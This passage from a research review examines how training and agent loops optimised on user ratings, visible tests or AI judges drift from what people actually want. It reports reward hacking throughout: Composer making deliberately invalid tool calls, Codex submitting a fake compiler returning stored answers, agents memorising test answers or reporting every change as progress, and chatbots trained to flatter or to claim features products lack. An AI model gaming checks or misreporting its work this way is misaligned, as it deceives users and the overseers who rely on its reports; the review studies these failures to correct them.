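Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%.

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye too often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation and messages containing "bye" had received twice as many hearts as average. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply when a user typed something unclear. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

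Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger one. Han and colleagues also found that the Love reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Because all three versions came from the same training recipe, the test shows that more weight on user reactions caused more hearts and more goodbyes. It did not measure whether users made worse decisions, and an unnecessary goodbye does far less harm than encouraging someone's drug use.

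The Love reward nonetheless predicted heart reactions accurately. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that past A/B tests had found. These scores can help developers predict which version users will react to more warmly, but they don't show whether users are reacting to good advice or to a goodbye.

### Retraining a coding model every few hours

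Programmers have better means of judging a model's work than people seeking sympathy do. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in model called Composer, which it retrains on its customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to catch serious regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

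Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reports no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller changes are. A surviving edit is probably a better sign of quality than a heart reaction, because programmers tend to remove code that visibly fails, though they may still keep an edit with a flaw they have not noticed.

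Live training also produced reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make deliberately invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Discarding an example has no direct effect on the behaviour in it, but penalties for honest attempts at hard tasks make those attempts less likely, so invalid calls can replace them without ever earning a reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as bad examples.

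A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward never discouraged asking, even when Composer made very few edits. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

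Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, they write, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and that developers can use any hack to find where the reward needs fixing.

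This is partly right. Cursor considers the user the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate, and live training replaces the simulation with real people. That removes much of the wrong-model gap but doesn't close the wrong-reward gap, because Cursor's software still has to turn what people do into a number. Neither hack required Composer to fool a customer. An invalid tool call might well have annoyed a programmer, but the software discarded the example before the annoyance could affect the reward. The clause about capturing what users want is also an assumption, and the two hacks disproved it.

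Users' work helped by giving Cursor real usage data in which the fall in editing stood out. But users' reactions alone had not stopped the fall, and people at the company had to interpret the trend and decide that it was a fault.

### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which the worst mistakes may go unnoticed, whereas in coding they are often obvious. The researchers, two of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, looked for signs that its chatbot Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depend on their values. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript seldom shows whether a person was harmed. Examples include writing every message a user sends to a romantic partner and confirming a user's belief that relatives are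 spying on them.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic, severe potential was rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was more common in personal matters, at about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. Over 95% of the classifications were within one severity level of a human's, but this is a fairly lenient test because there are only four levels.

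Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the baseline. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had occurred, ratings were well below the baseline for value judgements and actions, where users often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had written. Ratings stayed above the baseline for false beliefs, where a person who still believes in a conspiracy that the chatbot confirmed has no reason to rate the answer poorly.

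These correlations do not prove that users preferred the harmful parts. People who bring a personal crisis to a chatbot might be grateful for any patient reply, including one that challenges them, and the researchers could not observe how the same person would have rated a better answer. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and few people rate conversations at all. The pattern appeared in every subject area, so it is not just a result of some topics attracting better ratings. The low ratings after regret partly reflect how cases were selected, since the researchers used expressions of regret to identify some of them. Still, if users had generally noticed and disliked the harmful conversations, we would expect ratings below the baseline, and they were above it.

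Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would also favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers and applied best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32, using a standard reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. As n grew, the share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little. Developers can therefore build a reward model that does not strongly favour these answers, even though raw thumbs ratings might. But this model did not reliably select against them either, and the prompts were artificial.

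The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose during the year. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of the models, because different people were giving ratings, or because users became more willing to discuss personal problems, so the trend is not evidence that training on ratings made Claude worse.

### Do people prefer a sycophantic assistant?

Researchers can answer the question that thumbs ratings leave open by randomly assigning the kind of response people receive. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about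 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

That comparison set endorsement against disapproval, so some of the preference could be a dislike of being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected by chance. Those who preferred it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

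The same researchers also ran a three-week study with 1,364 participants, some of whom used no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral one did. By the end they were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, a company could collect ratings after every session for three weeks and never detect this effect, because users would be rating only the conversations.

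Preference for flattery may also level off. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions: to put accuracy above agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic, and one that left its ordinary behaviour unchanged. After a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

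Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned the four versions to 200 people discussing public policy and 198 people getting feedback on emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could not rule out modest differences. The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so additional sycophancy may have had little room to increase approval. If so, training on such ratings might keep a model sycophantic without making it much more so.

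The effects of flattery also depend on the task. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails or in how often people changed their opinions. Flattering someone about a complaint over headphones may do no measurable damage, but flattering them about a family quarrel could make an apology less likely.

### When feedback corrects the system

Ratings can correct an error only if users notice it before they rate. A made-up version of the booking problem shows how many of them would have to. Suppose a booking has failed, and 20% of users give a thumbs up to an honest reply that says so. If the chatbot falsely confirms the booking, 80% approve as long as they have not found out, and 5% approve if they have. Let v be the share of users who find out before rating. The approval rate for the lie is then

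0.8(1 − v) + 0.05v = 0.8 − 0.75v.

This is higher than the 20% for honesty whenever v is below 80%, so training would still favour lying even if half the users caught the chatbot doing it.

v depends on how visible the error is and how soon it appears. If a traveller discovers the missing booking at the airport, but the company collected the rating at the end of the chat, v is zero. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes. Cursor says it currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is soon enough for a crash but probably not for a security hole that someone exploits months later. Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating, which researchers call hindsight feedback, would raise v for delayed errors.

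Users may notice that a response is harmful or false and still approve of it. The simulated therapy users could see that the chatbot was encouraging a harmful urge, and they approved because that was what they wanted. In the booking example, if 30% of users still approved of the lie after finding out, lying would earn more approval than honesty at every value of v. Someone who enjoys being told they were right in an argument may feel the same way, and may never hear the other person's side. Collecting ratings later or more often would help only if living with the result changed the user's mind.

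The reaction also has to reach someone who can act on it. During the GPT-4o rollout, OpenAI's staff monitored user feedback and other signals over the weekend, and the feedback contributed to their decision to withdraw the update. Similar feedback from the A/B test had helped persuade them to launch it. Staff who review many conversations can recognise a pattern of flattery, while a user who sees only their own conversations may mistake the flattery for a good answer.

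## Can the gap widen during one long task, without retraining?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs tests and edits the program in response to failures, sometimes for hours. Its weights stay fixed, unlike those of the coding model that Cursor retrains on live use. But the agent tends to keep changes that raise its score and discard those that don't, so the program is still optimised for that score.

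Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of containing a shortcut that passes every test without doing the task, and no other attempt passes them all. If the agent makes 10 independent attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, it submits a shortcut about 10% of the time. With 100 attempts, that rises to about 63%. Real agents read the failure messages and build on earlier versions, so they can reach either a good solution or a shortcut much sooner.

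*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper limit on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 attempts. Wahi points out that limiting divergence does not guarantee safety, because a small change in behaviour can be enough to favour a shortcut the model already takes occasionally.

### Visible and held-out tests

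Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests, which the agent can run as it works, check features one at a time. The held-out tests check combinations of features that the specification also requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The researchers measured

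Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Δ tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th percentile of Δ, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest Δ was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The fit is weak (R² = 0.21), so task size is a poor predictor of Δ in any one run. Some large tasks also have few held-out tests. The SQL database task has only 11, so a single failure changes Δ by 9 points.

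Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, but deliberate cheating was rare. More often, features worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had created. A human programmer who tested one feature at a time could make the same mistake.

The most extreme case did involve cheating. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was supposed to write a compiler but produced a program that returned stored answers to the visible tests. The program passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure that ran Codex picked the fake compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

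Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at inferring the design that the specification and tests imply, but that no finite set of feature tests rewards everything the design requires. A simpler explanation for the trend is that when every model passes almost all the visible tests, Δ is roughly the share of held-out tests that a model fails. Models that are better at programming would then have smaller gaps even if they were just as inclined to cheat.

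A larger gap on larger tasks doesn't prove the gap grew during a run. When the researchers measured the gap (Δ) at each step, it persisted as the search continued, and the largest gaps often grew. The typical gap rose late in the run under two of the three search procedures and stayed fairly flat under the third.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a clearer trend. Agents spent 100 steps trying to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast each piece ran by itself, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained when using it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden score by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. Some of the changes may have been honest improvements to code that had little effect on total training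 time, so these figures may overstate deliberate exploitation.

The team also had the agents review their own history for signs of exploitation whenever the visible score improved. This reduced the share of optimisations that improved only the visible score, from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of ten algorithm problems, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% after the same reviews.

### How often agents try shortcuts

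Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, tested agents on 20 tasks with time limits of 2 to 10 hours, such as rebuilding a large software system in another programming language. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

An AI judge examined the logs and submitted work for signs of shortcuts. It found at least one attempt in 13.8% of runs and a shortcut in the final submission in 10.2% (132 runs). None of those 132 runs earned any reward. Desai and colleagues had used other agents to look for exploits before release, fixed the ones they found, and added checks that detected tampering and set the reward to zero. They treat their rates as lower bounds because the audit could miss a shortcut that left no trace, and such a run would look like an honest success.

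The rates also differed between models given the same tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Long tasks give agents more opportunities to cheat, but evidently not all models are equally likely to do so.

Runs in which the agent attempted a shortcut used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. An agent could therefore try a shortcut 2 to 20 times with the tokens needed for one honest attempt. The final checks ran after the agent had finished, so a reward of zero could not discourage shortcuts during the run.

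Some agents began taking shortcuts late in a run. One gave up on implementing a compiler's missing features after about 500 steps and began producing the outputs that the visible tests expected. Another did substantial honest work before taking a shortcut around step 1,500. These cases show that an agent can start taking shortcuts partway through a run, but they don't show that the risk rises steadily with time.

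### When the agent or a judge decides what counts as progress

Many tasks have no tests, so the agent or a second model has to judge whether a change was an improvement. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change: trusting the agent's report, asking a stronger model that could read the files and edits, and measuring simulated sign-ups. They ran each version three times, with six rounds per run. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

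| What decided | Changes kept, out of 18 | Kept changes that did not raise sign-ups | Average peak sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described every change as an improvement, so relying on its report meant keeping every change. The stronger model was more selective, but 44% of the changes it accepted lowered sign-ups, and it rejected three of the eight that would have raised them. The zero in the last row is true by definition, because that version kept a change only if sign-ups rose. The stronger model made none of these errors on a control task whose requirements it could check by reading the page.

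There is little evidence, and the result depends partly on how Park and Choi designed their simulated users. These users responded only to features such as page size and the number of steps. The researchers chose the effects of these features, and the stronger model had no access to them. If testimonials had attracted these users instead of just making pages longer, the stronger model might have done much better. The measurements also lacked the random variation of a real website.

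Sign-ups are also a proxy. In one round, the agent removed a step that verified email addresses. Sign-ups rose, but the stronger model flagged the change as a problem because it would let in unverified accounts, which might well matter to a real business.

Park and Choi began the work after an informal observation of one web service. For six weeks, an agent loop there judged its own progress and accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. When the operators made acceptance depend on outside results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. The observation had no comparison group, and the switch is not evidence that more people used the service.

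The same problem can arise in writing. Pan, He and colleagues' *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge to revise 23 college application essays five times. Three people rated each version on the same scale, without seeing any other version of that essay. The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell at the last revision. Another copy of the judge that was shown only one version at a time gave scores close to the human ratings, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange rather than general leniency.

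When the writer and judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human ratings improved in the later revisions. Both models are old, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current ones.

A more recent study, *AppliedScientist* (2026), reports better results from a system that revised 30 research papers using an AI reviewer's feedback. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the highest-scoring version of each paper. Scores from a second AI reviewer also rose, which the paper presents as evidence of real improvement. Because scores are noisy, picking the highest-scoring versions would raise the first reviewer's average even if the revisions did nothing. The second reviewer's scores are less affected by this selection,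 but that reviewer may favor the same features as the first. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores, and that cosmetic rewriting could raise the AI scores.

An optimised prompt can carry a judge's preferences into later tasks. Wahi cites a system whose explanations passed an AI judge 23.1% of the time before a prompt change and 80.0% after, although the system was no more precise at finding defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which the new prompt filled explanations with words the judge favoured. Tuning the judge did not reliably solve the problem. The tuned judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

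### When feedback improves the work

Feedback during a task often produces real gains. In one SWE-Marathon task, agents had to translate a robot-control model into another programming framework and make it faster. The best GPT-5.5 run cut response time from 65.88 to 6.08 milliseconds and still passed the hidden correctness checks. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that an agent loop improved a retrieval system's results to 1.63 times those of a hand-tuned version, averaged over 11 dates. The agent never checked whether its metric was sound, so a human researcher had to watch for gaming.

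The robot-control agents and the graphics-code agents both received feedback about speed. The robot-control score measured the time for the whole response and required correct outputs, so improving the score came close to achieving what the developers wanted. The graphics-code score measured the time for only one component, which might have little effect on the total time.

Broader tests do not always help. When Zhao and colleagues added combinations of features to the visible tests, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that the extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the right signal, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

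The feedback can also make cheating easier. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex write programs to identify Quranic verses in faulty speech transcripts. At first, the agents could see all the test recordings, and the failure reports included the correct answers. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex ran up to 30 and reduced its average error to about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely by storing answers to particular recordings.

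The researchers then held back some recordings, removed the answers from the reports, told both agents about the hidden test and isolated the runs from one another. Neither agent stored answers this time, though the experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered. Codex's visible scores were still much better than its held-out ones. The extra optimisation had widened this gap without making its programs worse, and they identified and separated held-out verses more accurately than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.121.

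The best program replaced a hand-built system in the real product. Its held-out error was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old system. Most of the difference came from one recording that contained no recitation, which the old system failed to reject. Without that part of the score, the old system's error was about 0.26, still more than three times the new program's.

The gap can widen once an agent has used up the easy improvements. In one of Park and Choi's runs, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by simplifying the process and making the page clearer. The next three added testimonials and other plausible features, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the agent reported progress after every change.

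An outside measurement can show when the gap has widened. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated system for training a language model. The system reached record scores on its internal metric while results on its external target stopped improving. It tested individual changes, found that gains on the internal metric no longer carried over to the external target, and stopped treating those gains as reliable evidence of progress. It could do this only because it had external results to compare with.

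## What goes wrong when a short-horizon objective steers a long-horizon system?

Even an accurate outside measurement can favour the wrong choice if it stops before the costs arrive. Suppose an action pays 1 now and costs 0.1 in each of the next 30 steps. Its discounted value is

1 − 0.1(γ + γ² + … + γ³⁰).

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | +0.90 |
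| 0.9 | 10 steps | +0.14 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | −1.58 |
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | −2.00 |

If doing nothing is worth 0, a system should take the action at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.99. The choice switches at γ ≈ 0.915, an effective horizon of about 12 steps. The rewards and dynamics are the same in every row, so a system could have a correct reward and a perfect world model and still choose badly. The three-gap identity does not cover this error because it uses the same horizon for every return.

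Companies usually measure outcomes over a fixed window instead of applying a discount factor. If each step is a day, a test that covers today and the next 7 days records +0.3 for this action, and one that covers today and the next 14 days records −0.4. Experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities put the typical length of an experiment at between 3 days and 3 months (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating for the Long Term*). A rating at the end of a chat covers only the first step. OpenAI blamed the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

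### Rating advice before its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that help people make a decision, such as which television to buy. The value of such advice depends on what happens after the conversation, but developers usually collect feedback as soon as it ends. The paper distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the user's state of mind afterwards, including their beliefs, and let s be the actual state of the world. U(s, z) is the utility the user can expect from acting on those beliefs in that world.

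foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that the user thinks likely

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that a world model predicts

The user's beliefs affect both values because they determine what the user does next. The foresight value also depends on how well the user expects things to turn out, so a chatbot can raise it by making a product sound better than it is.

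Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying one gives a utility of 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who believes with probability q that a set has 8K expects a utility of 2q − 1 from buying it. The shop sells only a 4K set. If the chatbot falsely claims that the set has 8K and raises q to 0.95, the customer expects a utility of 0.9, buys the set and gets −1. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. As in the earlier booking example, the lie earns a higher rating than honesty if the customer rates the chatbot immediately, but a lower one if the customer rates it later.

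Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. Each scenario offered three products, each with a price and eight features that only the chatbot could see. The customer needed a particular feature and could buy one product or none. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the better one. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

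They also calculated each customer's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8.

In the hindsight version, the simulated customer gave feedback only after learning whether the chosen product had the required feature. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1.

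| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, because no purchase can score below −1. The chatbots had learned to say that products had features they lacked, or features that the product information did not specify. The same pattern appeared in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

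The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
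|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot. The participants were shopping to meet an assigned requirement and did not spend their own money. They also learned the outcome within minutes, whereas a real customer might take months to discover a fault.

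Liang and colleagues also ran general benchmarks on models trained only in the simulated shop. The table gives some of the scores for Llama-3-8B. Higher scores are better except for sycophancy, which measures how much answers change with the user's stated preferences.

| Benchmark | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, accuracy on hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
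| HaluEval, accuracy on question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hindsight training also gave better results than immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of these differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them, but most are in the same direction. A chatbot that learned to mislead shoppers also became slightly less reliable on other tasks.

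### Is a wrong world model safe to use for hindsight?

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice on purpose would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore use a world model to simulate what happens after the conversation. They argue that this works even if the model is inaccurate, provided its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the user. For example, developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the chatbot's claims can't improve its rating by changing the predicted outcome.

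One test supports the argument. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

But the world model's errors can differ between recommendations even when they are independent of the chatbot's claims. Suppose a new laptop is worth 0.6 to a customer and a refurbished one is worth 0.2 because it will soon break. If the world model wrongly predicts that the refurbished laptop will last and assigns it a value of 0.8, hindsight training will teach the chatbot to recommend it. The customer is then worse off even if the chatbot makes no false claims. This is model exploitation, and keeping the conversation out of the prompt doesn't prevent it.

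The test with the smaller model does not show how serious this problem is, because it simulated whether a product had a certain feature, which the product information usually specified. Predicting whether a laptop will last, or whether a friendship will survive a harsh message, is much harder, and errors in those predictions are more likely to favour some recommendations over others.

The paper also has a theorem about how much hindsight is enough. If feedback covers N steps after the conversation, the measured difference in utility between two policies is within

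γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 36 for 100 steps and 0.65 for 500 steps. Hindsight may therefore need to cover several times the effective horizon before the limit becomes useful. The theorem covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the outcomes themselves are correct. A longer simulation reduces that error, but it also gives the world model more steps in which to go wrong.

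Even with hindsight, a user may also not know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that a $950 model was the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer would learn that the purchase met the requirement, but not that it cost $180 more than necessary. Satisfaction and utility matched more closely when the simulated customers received full information about the outcome, which real customers seldom have.

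Simulated hindsight is therefore a good way to remove one incentive to deceive users, even when the world model is imperfect. The quality of the advice still depends on how accurately that model ranks the options.

### Two early cases from online services

Online services ran into this problem long before chatbots. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. People searched again because they had not found what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads had become relatively more useful. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success by these measures.

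Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem by splitting the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't show whether a change would attract more of them. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, whereas more sessions per user suggest that they are satisfied enough to return. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments. Suppose people have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22, but if people later cut back to 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6.

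Kohavi and colleagues assumed that poor results would eventually drive people away, but they did not measure this in the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2013 Bing study that provides some evidence for it. When researchers deliberately made results worse, people first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

Google studied a slower effect called ad blindness, in which people become less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 20% at first, but people then become 20% less likely to click on any ad. Total clicks end up 4% below where they started, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The gradual change in people's habits is hard to separate from the immediate effect of showing different ads, which is often much larger and varies with the season.

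Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to measure how past experience with ads affects people's clicks. In the first, Google showed two groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. The second measured learning as it happened. Each day, Google showed the new ads to a fresh sample of people who normally saw the standard ones, and compared their clicks with those of people who had seen the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so the difference again reflected past experience.

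Google tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on drove the change. Google then cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and its researchers report that this benefited both users and the business.

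### How often do short-term and long-term results disagree?

The Bing bug is memorable because it was extreme. Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' paper thought that effects seldom change direction between the short and long run, and that published examples make reversals look more common than they are. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

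That is reassuring about ordinary product changes, though some effects may take longer than two months to appear. But a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year with the same rate of disagreement would make about 500 decisions that two-month results would not support. Longer-term evidence is scarce and selective, because companies usually end clearly harmful tests early and keep long tests for their most important changes.

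Reversals appear to be more common when a change affects the quality of content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment that removed some quality measures from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but eventually raised it. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), when Facebook tested sending fewer notifications, usage fell at first, but after a year the people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

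An effect can also keep the same direction but grow enough over time to change the right decision. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment on Pandora, a music service, that varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners from 2014 to 2016. The effect on listening after 21 months was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested. Suppose extra ads raise revenue per hour by 2%. Total revenue then rises by about 1% if listening falls by 1%, but drops by about 1% if listening falls by 3%. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that listening took over a year to settle after the number of ads changed.

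*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a field test of a new recommendation algorithm that aimed for longer-term use. The algorithm increased the number of days people were active over the next 60 days by 7% per recommendation shown, and the minutes they spent by more than 10%. It also led to slightly fewer immediate discoveries of new shows, so a company that judged it by discoveries alone would have rejected it.

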